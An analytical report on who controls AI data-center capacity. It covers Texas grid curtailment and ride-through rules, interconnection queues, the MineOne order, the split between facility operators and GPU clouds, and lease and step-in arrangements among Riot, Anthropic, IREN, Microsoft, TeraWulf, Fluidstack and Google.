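The date of a connection could therefore matter to a tenant. If one AI hall used a mine's old connection and an identical hall used a new one, the utility might be able to remotely switch off only the hall with the new connection. It could still cut off the other hall by opening a breaker at the substation, but it would have no duty to prepare for that in advance and might cut off other customers first.

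### A curtailment order, from grid operator to end user

Suppose a landlord opens a 300 MW campus in Texas in 2027 and leases it to two GPU clouds. The landlord holds the electricity contract and has generators that can supply 180 MW, or 60% of the site's demand. During a winter storm, homes use more electricity for heating just as power plants begin to freeze.

1. ERCOT calls on its reserves and on customers that have agreed to reduce their demand for payment.
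2. As the shortage grows, ERCOT warns large customers with backup generators that it may order them to use the generators or cut their demand.
3. When the market services run out, ERCOT directs the local utility to give the order.
4. The utility passes the order to the landlord, which starts its generators and takes up to 180 MW of demand off the grid.
5. If that isn't enough, ERCOT orders firm load shed. The utility consults the landlord if there is time, then disconnects the campus.
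6. The landlord divides the remaining 180 MW between the GPU clouds, and each cloud decides which of its customers' work to continue.

The Texas statute requires the customer to run its generators or cut its load, but doesn't specify whether a customer whose generators cover 60% of its demand must also cut the other 40%. If it must, the campus would be down to 180 MW at the fourth step instead of the fifth.

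ERCOT and the utility only withhold electricity in this sequence. The landlord and the GPU clouds choose which AI models stop. ERCOT and the utility probably couldn't make that choice, since they see only the campus's total demand. The landlord could give each cloud 90 MW, or keep one fully supplied and leave the other with almost nothing. A lease that guarantees a tenant a share of the backup power would limit the landlord's discretion.

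The end user is the last to hear. If the GPU cloud gets an hour's warning, it can save a copy of a training run and move its most important customers to another site, but without warning it has only until the batteries run out. An end user that buys computing from several clouds might barely notice, but one whose work all runs on this campus could be offline until the storm passes.

### Who bears the loss

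Core Scientific's customer agreements treat mandatory curtailment as force majeure, so a tenant can't claim damages from the company for the lost computing. The tenant usually can't recover damages from the utility either, because utilities tend to limit their liability for outages in their terms of service.

Force majeure excuses the landlord from supplying power, but the tenant may still owe rent. Whether the tenant can stop paying in the meantime depends on a separate clause, which a take-or-pay lease may well not include. CoreWeave's contract with Core Scientific is private, so outsiders can't tell which company would bear this part of the cost.

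A rent waiver would offset only a small part of the sales a tenant loses during a curtailment. By the earlier estimates for a 100 MW hall, a 12-hour curtailment would cost the tenant about $1.4 million in sales, and waiving rent for those hours would save it about $200,000.

If a GPU cloud provider's contracts with its customers excuse it during grid emergencies, the customers bear the loss of the computing they had reserved. If the contracts don't excuse it, the provider has to compensate its customers and can't claim anything from its landlord. A careful provider would use the same definition of force majeure in its lease and its customer contracts, though a large AI developer may have the bargaining power to refuse.

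Voluntary curtailment programs are the most likely source of disputes. A landlord that accepted interruptible power for a lower price, or took payments to reduce demand, would struggle to argue that the resulting cut was outside its control. The case is less clear if the landlord agreed to curtailment because ERCOT would not otherwise have connected the site. The tenant benefited from that agreement too, because without it there might have been no hall to rent. The parties can avoid the dispute by listing in the lease the programs the landlord may join and the hours of interruption the tenant will accept.

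### What backup generators can sustain

Batteries keep the computers running for the minutes it takes to start the generators. The generators can run until they run out of fuel or break down, but they have to power the cooling as well as the computers. If the ratios of gross to computing capacity that Core Scientific and TeraWulf report are a fair guide, 100 MW of computers need roughly 120 to 155 MW of generation.

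A large diesel generator burns around 70 gallons of fuel per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the hall would use 200,000 to 260,000 gallons a day, or about 25 to 30 tanker trucks. A landlord can store enough for a short emergency. In a longer one, the landlord depends on deliveries, perhaps over icy roads, when hospitals and other data centers also want diesel. Gas generators don't need trucks, but the gas supply can fail in the same storm as the grid, as it did in Texas in February 2021.

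Environmental permits may also limit how long the generators can run. Under Senate Bill 6, an order from ERCOT doesn't authorize a customer to exceed emissions limits. A landlord that had used up its permitted hours would have to cut its load instead, even if it still had fuel.

Backup generators protect a data center well against an outage of a few hours, but poorly against frequent supply interruptions under an interruptible contract. They do not protect it against a government order to close the site.

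### When switching to backup is the problem

Data centers can threaten the grid by switching to backup power too quickly. A short circuit on a power line makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, and a data center's equipment may respond by switching to batteries or generators. If several large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has more power than it needs, which can make its frequency unstable. In its *PUCT Report* (2026), ERCOT said it had identified many events since October 2022 in which large computing sites dropped off the grid during a typical disturbance.

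In July 2026 the state regulator approved a rule that requires large computing sites to stay connected during such disturbances. For example, a site must stay connected for at least two seconds if the voltage falls to between 80% and 90% of its normal level, and for 0.15 seconds if it falls below 35%. Sites that were running by November 14, 2025, are exempt, as are some that had signed their agreements by then. A site loses the exemption if it later expands enough to need a new connection study.

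Under this rule, a customer whose site fails to ride through a disturbance normally has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to propose a solution and 180 to carry it out. But if ERCOT decides the site poses an imminent risk to the grid, it can order that site to disconnect and keep it off until the customer shows that it can comply.

This duty is awkward for a landlord that leases out powered shells. It falls on the electricity customer, and ERCOT measures compliance where the site connects to the grid, but the equipment that reacts to the voltage dip may belong to a tenant. One tenant's badly adjusted power supplies could therefore lead ERCOT to disconnect a whole campus, including tenants that did nothing wrong. The landlord would need a right in each lease to inspect this equipment and have it changed.

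Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large industrial electricity users, argued that ERCOT can't impose standards on retail customers and proposed turning the requirements into guidance. The Texas Blockchain Council, a mining trade group, made a similar objection and joined two energy companies, Vistra and Intersect, in arguing that the rule was unlawfully retroactive. ERCOT rejected both arguments in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), and the regulator approved the rule. If a court sided with the industrial users, ERCOT might have to work through the utilities, which have their own contracts with the customers.

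### Deciding who gets connected

Governments and grid operators have more freedom to choose among sites that are still waiting for power. By August 2026, developers had asked ERCOT to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the grid's 2024 peak. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections that month while the state audited the requests. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reported that projects could be denied access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community.

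A tenant may have signed a lease, paid for construction and ordered chips by the time such a pause begins. It would have no contract with the grid operator and might have to rely on its landlord to answer the state's questions. A pause also makes the existing grid connections at converted mines more valuable and strengthens their landlords' position in negotiating new leases.

Texas has also changed how it studies new sites, which it used to consider one at a time. Studies often had to be repeated when there were several large projects in the same area. Under the Batch Zero process, approved in June 2026, ERCOT studies projects of 75 MW or more together, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT has separate eligibility rules for loads that it will study and allocate in the batch (ERCOT, 2026). A project that misses the batch could wait much longer than a similar one that gets in.

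Senate Bill 6 goes further by allowing reserved grid capacity to be reallocated. A developer must make a financial commitment, such as a deposit for each megawatt, to reserve capacity. The law requires the regulator to set uniform rules for when that capacity may go to other customers. Texas can therefore redirect capacity from a slow project to a faster one, even though the slow project's developer has put up money for it.

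Other parts of the country may soon adopt similar rules. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission, found most grid operators' rules for connecting large users inadequate and told them to write new ones, according to Utility Dive.

### Power granted for a stated use

Texas mostly regulates how much electricity a site uses, but a supplier can also control what the electricity is used for. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's government-owned utility, began doing this after bitcoin miners rushed to apply for its cheap hydroelectric power. In 2019 the province's energy regulator created a separate customer class for blockchain computing and reserved 300 MW for new projects in that class. These customers had to accept up to 300 hours of interruptions a year.

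As other demand for electricity grew, Hydro-Québec asked the regulator in November 2022 for permission to withdraw the roughly 270 MW of the block that it had not yet assigned to miners. It could then redirect that electricity to other uses, such as heating homes or running factories, without seizing any buildings or machines.

A miner with power granted for blockchain use may need the utility's consent to run AI chips on the same supply, even if it owns the land, the substation and the building. If the utility refuses, the miner can keep mining or give up the power, and an AI tenant's lease would be worth little. Before signing, a tenant would have to check the permitted use in the supply contract as well as in the lease.

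A rule of this kind can distinguish between industries, but it can't easily distinguish between two AI companies, because their chips draw power in much the same way. A 2023 Quebec law allowed the government to be more selective by requiring ministerial approval for connections of 5 MW or more. That November the government allocated 956 MW among 11 industrial projects, leaving other companies without an allocation.

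Some US states have moved in the opposite direction. Core Scientific, which is developing a 100 MW site at Muskogee, Oklahoma, reported that a 2024 state law forbids discriminatory electricity rates for miners and requires any regulation of mining to apply to traditional data centers too. Such a law makes conversion easier because the owner stays in the same legal category when it replaces its machines.

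### The MineOne order

On May 13, 2024, President Joe Biden ordered MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell its bitcoin-mining property in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within 120 days and remove equipment from it. MineOne had bought the land in 2022 and built a mine there, within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. The order cited the site's closeness to the base and the risk that its foreign-made equipment could be used for spying.

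Biden acted on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for national security risks. Its powers cover company takeovers and some purchases and leases of land near military sites. MineOne had not notified the committee of its purchase, and the committee learned of it through a tip from the public.

A few days before the order, the US bitcoin miner CleanSpark had announced an agreement to buy MineOne's two Cheyenne sites, which had 75 MW of power in total, for about $18.75 million. That is $250,000 per megawatt, a sixth of the $1.5 million per megawatt that Riot later paid in its settlement with Rhodium. The two deals covered different things, but an owner that has to sell by a deadline is in a poor position to negotiate a higher price.

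The order applied to the land's ownership and to the equipment on the site. The local utility could still supply the site, so the power remained useful to a new owner. The order didn't need to identify who was using the computers. Any customer with machines in a building covered by such an order would risk losing its place, even if it raised no security concern.

A forced sale lets the government exclude an owner but not choose the next one. The committee could veto a buyer that MineOne proposed. A government could come close to choosing the buyer by objecting to all the others, but it would need a plausible security reason each time.

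Governments have more choice over who uses a resource when they own it. A July 2025 presidential order directs federal agencies to authorize data centers on suitable federal land, according to Core Scientific. An agency that chooses the developer for a site can attach conditions to the lease, perhaps including limits on who may use the computers.

The US government's strongest power over computing that already exists probably comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to prioritize contracts needed for national defense. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. A president could try to use it to get a government agency, or an AI developer working for one, priority access to a GPU cloud. The cloud company might challenge the order in court, and its displaced customers would want to know whether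 their contracts excused the company from serving them. The order would have to go to the company that controls the chips, since only that company could provide access to them.

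## Who runs the machines: facility operators, GPU clouds and end users

A data center needs someone to maintain its power, cooling and physical security, and someone to administer its computers, which includes deciding whose workloads they run. Different companies often do these two jobs, and the one that maintains the facility usually can't log in to the computers.

### What a facility operator can do

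A facility operator can stop the computers by opening a breaker or turning off the cooling. A rack that draws 140 kW gives off 140 kW of heat, about as much as 90 household space heaters. Chips slow down as they overheat and then shut themselves off to avoid damage. The computers in a densely packed hall can therefore stop within minutes of losing cooling, even if the power stays on.

Refusing entry takes longer to hurt the tenant. Large clusters of AI chips break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians can clear some faults remotely by restarting a machine, but others require someone on site to replace a chip or cable. A tenant whose technicians couldn't get in would lose a few machines at first and more every week.

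The operator can also delay repairs. If a cooling pump fails and the operator takes three weeks to replace it, the tenant may have to run its chips at reduced power. The delay could be due to a shortage of pumps, a poor contractor or a dispute over rent, and the tenant may struggle to prove which. Fixed response times in the contract help, because the tenant then only has to show that the operator missed them.

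These actions affect a whole room, row or rack at a time. If a GPU cloud has spread a customer's work across machines that other customers also use, the operator can't target that customer alone. It also can't use the idle chips without seizing and wiping them, which would normally be illegal.

### The cooling failure at CyrusOne

On the night of November 27, 2025, the cooling failed at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, that houses the trading computers of CME Group, one of the world's largest futures exchanges. CME had to halt trading in futures on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities for more than ten hours. CyrusOne, a colocation company that competes with Core Scientific for tenants, owns and runs the building.

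CME owned the building until 2016, when it sold it to CyrusOne and leased back the space it needed. CME probably knew the building better than most tenants, but it still had to wait for CyrusOne's engineers to restart the chillers and bring in temporary cooling equipment. It also had a backup site, but didn't switch to it because early information suggested a short outage. A tenant in this position needs the operator to estimate the repair time accurately as well as make the repair.

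The failure shows that an operator's control of the cooling is enough to stop a large, well-prepared tenant. It was an accident, so it isn't evidence that an operator would shut out a tenant on purpose. Nobody else gained use of CME's computers during the outage.

A deliberate shutdown would probably last longer than an accidental one. After an accident, the operator wants to restore service quickly, partly because its other customers are watching. A GPU cloud could easily survive a ten-hour outage, but an operator that wanted a higher rent could keep the data hall shut down until the tenant agreed or a court intervened.

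The tenant's legal position also depends on the cause of the outage. Data center contracts often cap the operator's liability for outages, but courts in many US states won't apply such a cap to deliberate harm. An operator that wanted to pressure a tenant would therefore have good reason to make a deliberate outage look like a breakdown or a slow repair. To prove otherwise, the tenant would need the maintenance records and cooling-control logs, which the operator keeps.

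### What only the administrator can do

The company that administers the machines holds the passwords for their management software. It uses a program called a scheduler to assign jobs to chips. It can put one customer's job ahead of another's, close a customer's account, or erase the data on a group of machines and reassign the machines to another customer. Its staff can do all this from another city.

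The administrator can therefore also withhold capacity, and much more selectively than the facility operator can. It can cut off one customer while the next machine in the same rack keeps running for another.

Some companies do part of both jobs. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific had full control of some 135,500 mining machines of its own. It had partial control of about 15,900 more in its hosted mining business, where it deploys, monitors, repairs and optimizes machines that belong to customers. In its colocation business, customers manage their own hardware, so Core Scientific controlled only the power, cooling and physical access for CoreWeave's machines.

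The difference has become an issue in Malikie Innovations' patent case against Core Scientific. Malikie sued in May 2025, according to Law360's *Malikie Innovations Ltd. et al v. Core Scientific, Inc* (2025). Its November 2025 amended complaint mentions Core Scientific's Denton site, according to ExParte's *Malikie Innovations Ltd v. Core Scientific Inc*. In March 2026 a judge in the Eastern District of Texas refused to move the case to another part of the state.

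US patent law makes a company liable if it makes, uses or sells a patented invention without permission, so it matters who uses a computer. Core Scientific uses its own mining machines, but Bloomberg Government reported its defense that it only provides CoreWeave with space for the equipment at issue.

Core Scientific's small maintenance business could complicate this defense, because its staff sometimes work on CoreWeave's equipment for an extra charge. But a technician who replaces a cable doesn't decide what the machine computes. If the court accepts that distinction, its ruling will support the view that a colocation landlord doesn't control its tenants' computing, though it won't settle when the landlord may cut the power.

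### A GPU cloud in a rented hall

Core Scientific runs the building at Denton, and CoreWeave runs the chips inside it. Either company can therefore stop an end user's work, but only CoreWeave can give the chips to another customer.

An injury lawsuit gives a rare indication that OpenAI may be an end user at Denton. A worker there alleged that one or more high-voltage transformers failed while being switched on and sprayed burning oil, causing severe burns. Blockspace's *Core Scientific, OpenAI named in worker comp lawsuit alleging “transformer explosion”* reported that the worker sued nine companies, including Core Scientific, CoreWeave, OpenAI, the data center company T5 and several electrical and engineering firms. Being named as a defendant doesn't prove that OpenAI's models run there, but OpenAI would have little other reason to be involved with the site.

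This arrangement exposes the end user to failures or disputes at two companies instead of one. But a GPU cloud with halls in many places may be able to move the end user's work if one landlord fails to deliver. An end user that leased a single building would have to arrange the move itself.

### Anthropic's direct lease at Rockdale

Anthropic is reportedly leasing capacity directly from Riot Platforms, without a GPU cloud in between, at Rockdale, Texas, the campus where Riot's subsidiary Whinstone twice cut off Rhodium's machines. In August 2026 Riot Platforms (2026) announced the 20-year lease for 191 MW of critical IT load, describing the tenant only as a leading AI lab. Bloomberg identified the tenant as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026).

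The lease should bring Riot about $9.1 billion, or $2.4 million per megawatt a year, almost exactly the rate Anthropic agreed with TeraWulf in Kentucky. Riot expects to spend $11 million to $12 million per megawatt on the building, or $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion in total. Filling it with computers would cost about $5.7 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of hardware costs. Riot has not said who will buy the computers.

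If Anthropic runs the machines, it can move them between training new models and serving existing ones without asking anyone, and no cloud company can promise them to a competitor. But Anthropic also has to install and maintain the machines, and replace them as they age.

Riot could still withhold the power and cooling if it runs the plant. It hasn't said who will run it, but it calls the contract a "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement" and expects operating costs to take 10% to 20% of the revenue, or $44 million to $90 million a year. Taxes and insurance would account for some of this, but the amount and the contract's name both suggest Riot will handle at least part of the facility's operation.

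Riot Platforms will have to wait at least 20 years to redirect the building. It told investors on its earnings call that the first 96 MW should open in December 2027, when the tenant will start to pay rent. The 20-year term begins when the rest opens in June 2028. The tenant also has two five-year extension options, so it could stay until 2058.

These extensions would add about $7 billion, or $3.7 million per megawatt a year. That is 54% more than the average over the first 20 years, but rent increases of about 3% a year would produce the same figure. The tenant therefore seems to have fixed its rent for the extensions in advance. If power is still scarce in 2048, Riot may not be able to charge the market price for it.

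The building's design also ties the two companies together. Riot is building to the tenant's latest specifications, which the tenant has now finalized. A hall designed around one company's machines may need expensive changes before another can use it, so Riot would gain less from a vacancy than the owner of a standard hall would.

### IREN and Microsoft

The bitcoin miner IREN operates both the facility and the GPU cloud at its campus in Childress, Texas. In November 2025 it agreed to give Microsoft access to Nvidia GB300 chips for five years, for about $9.7 billion (IREN, 2025). IREN planned to install the chips through 2026 in new liquid-cooled data centers with 200 MW of critical IT load. It agreed to buy the chips and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion.

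Microsoft will pay IREN $9.7 million per megawatt a year, four times what Riot will receive at Rockdale, because the price includes the chips. Even if the chips are worthless after five years, IREN will have $3.9 million per megawatt a year left after paying for them to cover the building, electricity, staff and interest. This helps to explain why some landlords want to own the chips too. But IREN risks having to find another customer after five years instead of twenty.

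Because IREN controls both the power and the chips, it could cut Microsoft off or give the chips to someone else. Microsoft is protected by its contract and by IREN's need for its money. IREN's chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, said in November 2026 that Microsoft's payments, backed by its AAA credit rating, were supporting the financing of IREN's data centers, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). Diverting Microsoft's chips to a higher-paying customer could make IREN's debts harder to refinance.

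Microsoft also has money at risk, because it agreed to pay 20% of the contract's value, or about $1.9 billion, in advance. This prepayment helps to buy machines that Microsoft won't own. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up* that it equals a third of the cost of the chips.

The customer can also delay the work. In November 2026 IREN postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized contract revenue because Microsoft had asked for a change to the network that connects the chips. The target moved from the end of the year to January 2027, or February at the latest. IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said Microsoft wanted the change to serve the newest AI models. He called the extra cost immaterial and said the change wouldn't trigger any penalties.

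Even without a penalty, a delay costs the chip owner money if it postpones acceptance, the customer's confirmation that a rack has passed the tests in the contract. The monthly fee starts on the day of acceptance, according to *GPU Cluster Acceptance, Explained* (Sean, 2026), so the chip owner's expensive hardware earns nothing until then. If the machines fail the tests, the customer may be able to delay the fee or recover its prepayment. But the test period is short, and a customer that doesn't respond may be treated as having accepted the machines.

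Microsoft may also take its future business elsewhere. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reported that Microsoft was reviewing projects linked to IREN and two other GPU clouds, Nebius and Nscale. It was dropping some developments it considered risky and deciding whether to sign new cloud agreements. A very large customer can leave a supplier with half-finished halls even if it has no control over the halls.

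The table compares the three arrangements. It leaves out the utility, which can cut the power in all of them.

| Arrangement | Who can withhold | Who can redirect during the contract | Who can redirect when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cloud rents the hall (CoreWeave at Denton) | Core Scientific, hall by hall; CoreWeave, customer by customer | CoreWeave, within the limits of its customer contracts | CoreWeave, when a customer contract ends; Core Scientific, when the hall's term ends |
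| End user leases the building (Anthropic at Rockdale) | Riot, if it runs the plant | Anthropic, among its own projects | Riot, from 2048 at the earliest |
| Landlord owns the chips (IREN and Microsoft) | IREN, through the power or the software | Microsoft, among its own uses; IREN, but probably only in breach | IREN, after five years |

### What a GPU cloud has promised its customers

A GPU cloud that can reassign its chips in minutes may be bound by contract not to. Before it listed its shares in March 2025, CoreWeave told investors that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts, which are typically take-or-pay and run for two to five years. The other 4% came from customers that rent chips on demand and can't count on having them the next day.

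A cloud's freedom to reassign machines under a committed contract depends on what the contract reserves. If it reserves a dedicated cluster, a specified group of machines for one customer's use alone, the cloud can't lend those machines to anyone else, even when they are idle. If it promises only a number of chips of a certain type, the cloud can move the customer to equivalent machines and reuse the original ones. Dedicated clusters suit large training runs because the chips have to be on the same fast network.

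Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend service, even on a dedicated cluster, if the customer doesn't pay, breaks the law or threatens the security of the network. The provider can do this through software, without evicting anyone or moving equipment. A customer with a billion-dollar contract will try to limit the right to suspend service to serious cases and to require notice first.

Resale clauses determine whether a customer can pass its capacity on to someone else. Cloud providers often forbid customers to resell computing without permission, so that they know who is using the chips and don't have to compete with their own customers. But a provider may agree to resale for a large order. In June 2025 Reuters reported that CoreWeave would supply computing to Google, which would sell it to OpenAI. In such a chain, Google can decide who uses the capacity it has bought, and CoreWeave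 may deal with the end user only indirectly.

Assignment means transferring a contract to another company. Commercial contracts commonly require the other party's consent, with exceptions for transfers to a related company or a buyer of the whole business. A struggling AI developer might want to sell its place on a scarce cluster to a rival, and a consent clause would let the cloud provider refuse and perhaps take the chips back.

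CoreWeave's lenders also restrict what it can do. It has borrowed against its chips and the customer contracts that pay for them. If it gave a customer's cluster to a higher bidder, it could face a claim from the customer and default on the loan it used to buy the chips.

### When the chips come off contract

A GPU cloud is most free to redirect chips when a customer's contract expires. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that contracts will expire on more than 130,000 chips in 2027 and about 170,000 more in 2028, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026). In recent Nvidia racks, 130,000 chips would draw about 240 to 250 MW, half of what Core Scientific was billing for in the third quarter of 2026. Chips whose contracts end so soon are probably older models, which use less power.

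CoreWeave can offer these chips to their current users at a new price or to another customer. It can do either without breaking a contract, interrupting the power or moving a rack. An AI developer that hasn't negotiated a right to renew could therefore lose thousands of chips without having missed a payment.

Intrator said that customers were already competing for the capacity, which is a weaker claim than the headline's "already spoken for" because competing customers haven't yet signed for the chips. He also has an interest in reassuring investors that the chips won't stand idle. But the 20% rise in H100 rents in early 2026 suggests that demand for older chips has been strong. If that demand lasts, the present users may have to pay more or lose the chips to companies that will.

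Current users have some advantages. Their software and data are already on the machines, so staying spares them the cost and delay of a move, and CoreWeave avoids losing income while a new customer sets up. A user that has already secured newer chips elsewhere is in an even stronger position because it can let the old contract lapse.

Core Scientific can choose a new tenant for one of its halls only when CoreWeave's 12-year term ends. During that term, CoreWeave could sign two to six successive customers on contracts of two to five years, replacing the chips as necessary. But if demand falls, CoreWeave would have to find new customers at lower prices while still paying Core Scientific for the hall into the late 2030s.

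## Rights to take over a lease or claim the next building

Some companies can influence who uses a data center without owning or occupying it. They can guarantee a tenant's rent in exchange for the right to take the tenant's place if the tenant fails, or they can reserve space that the landlord has not yet leased or built. Google has used the first method at several TeraWulf sites, and the chipmaker AMD is using both at Core Scientific's sites.

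### Google's place behind Fluidstack

In August 2025 the GPU cloud Fluidstack agreed to rent two buildings at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, with a combined critical IT load of more than 200 MW. Google agreed to cover $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations if Fluidstack didn't. Days later Fluidstack took a third building, which brought the total to more than 360 MW and Google's backstop to $3.2 billion, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), an announcement by Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley.

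Google has guaranteed just under half of the $6.7 billion that the leases should bring in over their ten-year terms. That is about $8.9 million per megawatt, close to Lake Mariner's construction cost of roughly $9.1 million per megawatt. At Abernathy, Texas, Google backs $1.3 billion of a 25-year, $9.5 billion commitment, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*. That is only 14% of the revenue, but still about $7.7 million per megawatt. The size of Google's guarantees therefore seems to depend more on construction costs than on the rent owed.

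The terms are in a recognition agreement, a contract in which a landlord accepts a third party's right to cure a tenant's default or take over the lease. TeraWulf attached a form of this agreement to a filing in August 2025. The landlord, Akela Data, is a TeraWulf subsidiary that rents the site from another TeraWulf company, which rents it from the owner, Somerset Operating Company.

Google's right to take over Fluidstack's lease would be of little use if one of the leases above it ended. So Akela had to assure Google that Fluidstack could cure a default by either TeraWulf company, and could keep its buildings if the default ended those companies' leases.

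### From a missed payment to a new tenant

Suppose Fluidstack stops paying rent on one of the first two buildings. The agreement sets out what happens next:

1. Akela has to warn Google before it tries to end the lease. Google then has 15 days to say that it will pay the missing rent, and 30 days from receiving a correct invoice to pay it.
2. If the rent stays unpaid long enough to count as a default under the lease, Akela must notify Google immediately. It must do the same if Fluidstack becomes insolvent.
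3. Google has 30 days to check the facts and decide whether to take over the lease or let Akela terminate it.
4. If Google takes over, it pays the overdue rent and becomes the tenant. The companies have 15 days to sign the transfer, and if they don't, the agreement treats it as signed.
5. If Google lets the lease end, it pays Akela a termination fee.

During the first six years of the lease, the agreement requires Google to take over if the equipment installed in the building could draw at least half of an agreed amount of power. Google can pay the fee and leave only after those six years or if the equipment is below that threshold. TeraWulf's summary of the agreement, however, describes the decision as a free choice for Google. The published form of the agreement leaves the number of megawatts blank.

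If Fluidstack is late with the rent but not insolvent, Google can also postpone the decision by paying whatever rent Fluidstack misses. Akela then pursues Fluidstack for the money, in court if necessary, and passes on what it recovers to Google. Fluidstack keeps the building only as long as Google is willing to pay. Google could probably ask for a lot in return, such as a say in which customers Fluidstack serves.

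| Google's decision | When it is available | Who chooses the next user |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | After a payment default or insolvency; compulsory in the first six years if the building is at least half equipped | Google, as tenant |
| Pay the termination fee | After six years, or if the building is less than half equipped | Akela, with Google as a part-owner |
| Pay the rent and wait | If the rent is late but Fluidstack is not insolvent | Fluidstack, until Google stops waiting |

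If Fluidstack defaulted in some other way, such as by breaking a safety rule, Akela would have to give Google 30 days' notice before ending the lease. Google could take over the lease but wouldn't have to.

The written terms let Google replace Fluidstack within 45 days of Akela's notice. Replacing it could take much longer in a bankruptcy, because Fluidstack could ask the court for permission to keep its lease, as Rhodium did with its contracts at Rockdale.

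### Paying the fee can buy the landlord

After paying the termination fee, Google would receive a share of Akela equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the property. TeraWulf estimated in 2025 that the first two buildings would cost $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or up to about $2 billion for 200 MW. At a cost of $2 billion, paying the full $1.8 billion fee would give Google around 90% of Akela.

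The real share could be much smaller. TeraWulf left the fee schedule out of its filing, and the fee may well fall over time as TeraWulf repays its debts. But a large stake in Akela could give Google more lasting control than the lease would, because a majority owner of the landlord can usually help choose every tenant after the lease ends.

Core Scientific avoided this risk in its deal with AMD. According to StatementDog, the company told investors on its earnings call that AMD's credit support does not include the equity step-in rights found in some other deals. If a tenant backed by AMD failed, Core Scientific would still own the whole building.

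### The customers and chips already inside

A takeover could displace Fluidstack customers that had paid all their bills. The agreement protects only customers whose contracts with Fluidstack for colocation and managed services require at least 200 MW. If such a customer still has equipment in the building, Google must offer it continued use at a commercially reasonable rent for up to 12 months or until the lease's initial term ends, whichever comes first.

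Anthropic leases capacity at Lake Mariner through Fluidstack (Oladimeji, 2026, *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic*). If its contract is large enough, Anthropic could count on up to a year to find other space. Google could then use the building to run its own Gemini models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude, or lease it to someone else. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it has a reason to be accommodating, but the agreement wouldn't require it to let Anthropic stay.

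Taking over the lease would give Google the hall but not the chips, unless it already owned them. The agreement allows for Google owning some of the equipment. If Fluidstack's lease ends, Google has up to 120 days to remove its property, and it pays no rent during that time if it has chosen to pay the termination fee. Akela might therefore have to wait about four months before handing the hall to another tenant.

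Other equipment owners have negotiated similar rights. In its filing, TeraWulf mentions two more recognition agreements with "certain providers" whose property Fluidstack will use in the buildings, but doesn't name them or say what they provide. These providers can cure some of Fluidstack's defaults and, in some circumstances, take over its leases. Those rights would make sense if the providers own or finance the chips, because paying a few months' rent is much cheaper than moving thousands of chips. TeraWulf doesn't explain in the filing what happens if Google and a provider both want the same lease.

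### Google's stake in TeraWulf

TeraWulf paid for the first $1.8 billion of Google's backstop with warrants that let Google buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares, or roughly 8% of the company, for one cent each. Those shares would be worth about $480 million at the closing price of $11.70 reported by 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026).

The warrants give Google no vote until it uses them to buy shares. It can do so once the relevant lease begins or an agreed construction deadline passes. With an 8% stake, Google could make its views known but couldn't choose TeraWulf's tenants. The recognition agreement gives it much more direct control over a particular building, but only if Fluidstack defaults.

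Google's backstop takes effect for each building only when the lease term begins there, so Google was not guaranteeing Fluidstack's rent during construction. TeraWulf says the first $600 million took effect in July 2026, when it finished delivering one of the buildings. According to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf’s AI Leasing Revenue Reaches 71% as Data Center Shift Accelerates*, a long enough delay may allow a customer to terminate its lease. The landlord could then lose both the tenant and the promised guarantee.

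### Anthropic's lease in Kentucky

At TeraWulf's Justified campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, Anthropic is itself the tenant. In July, TeraWulf (2026) announced the 20-year lease for about 401 MW and said it expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the roughly $19 billion of rent, but did not name the provider. In November it announced that Google would provide the support. Google's backstop covers part of Anthropic's obligations, according to 财联社's *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (2026).

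TeraWulf filed a form of this agreement too. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a term much like the one at Lake Mariner. During the first six years, Google can't abandon a lease if the building holds enough Google-designed tensor processing units (TPUs) to use at least half of the power set aside for Anthropic. Google would presumably have to take over the lease instead. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to use several gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027.

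At Lake Mariner, any company's equipment counts toward the halfway mark. If Brinsa's account is right, only Google's chips count at Justified, so Google could walk away from a building that Anthropic had filled with Nvidia chips. TeraWulf's lenders would rather have Google bound to the lease, so they have a reason to prefer that Anthropic install Google's TPUs. The guarantee might therefore affect which chips Anthropic installs, even if it doesn't require Google's.

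Anthropic has a lot to lose from a default. *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, published by the Kentucky Public Service Commission, estimates that TeraWulf will spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and permanent site infrastructure, while Anthropic will fund about $10 billion of computing equipment. If Google took over the lease, it would have the right to use the hall, which would be full of machines that Anthropic had paid for. The two companies would have to agree on a sale, a rental or a removal date for the machines, and anyone other than Google would need its permission to run them there.

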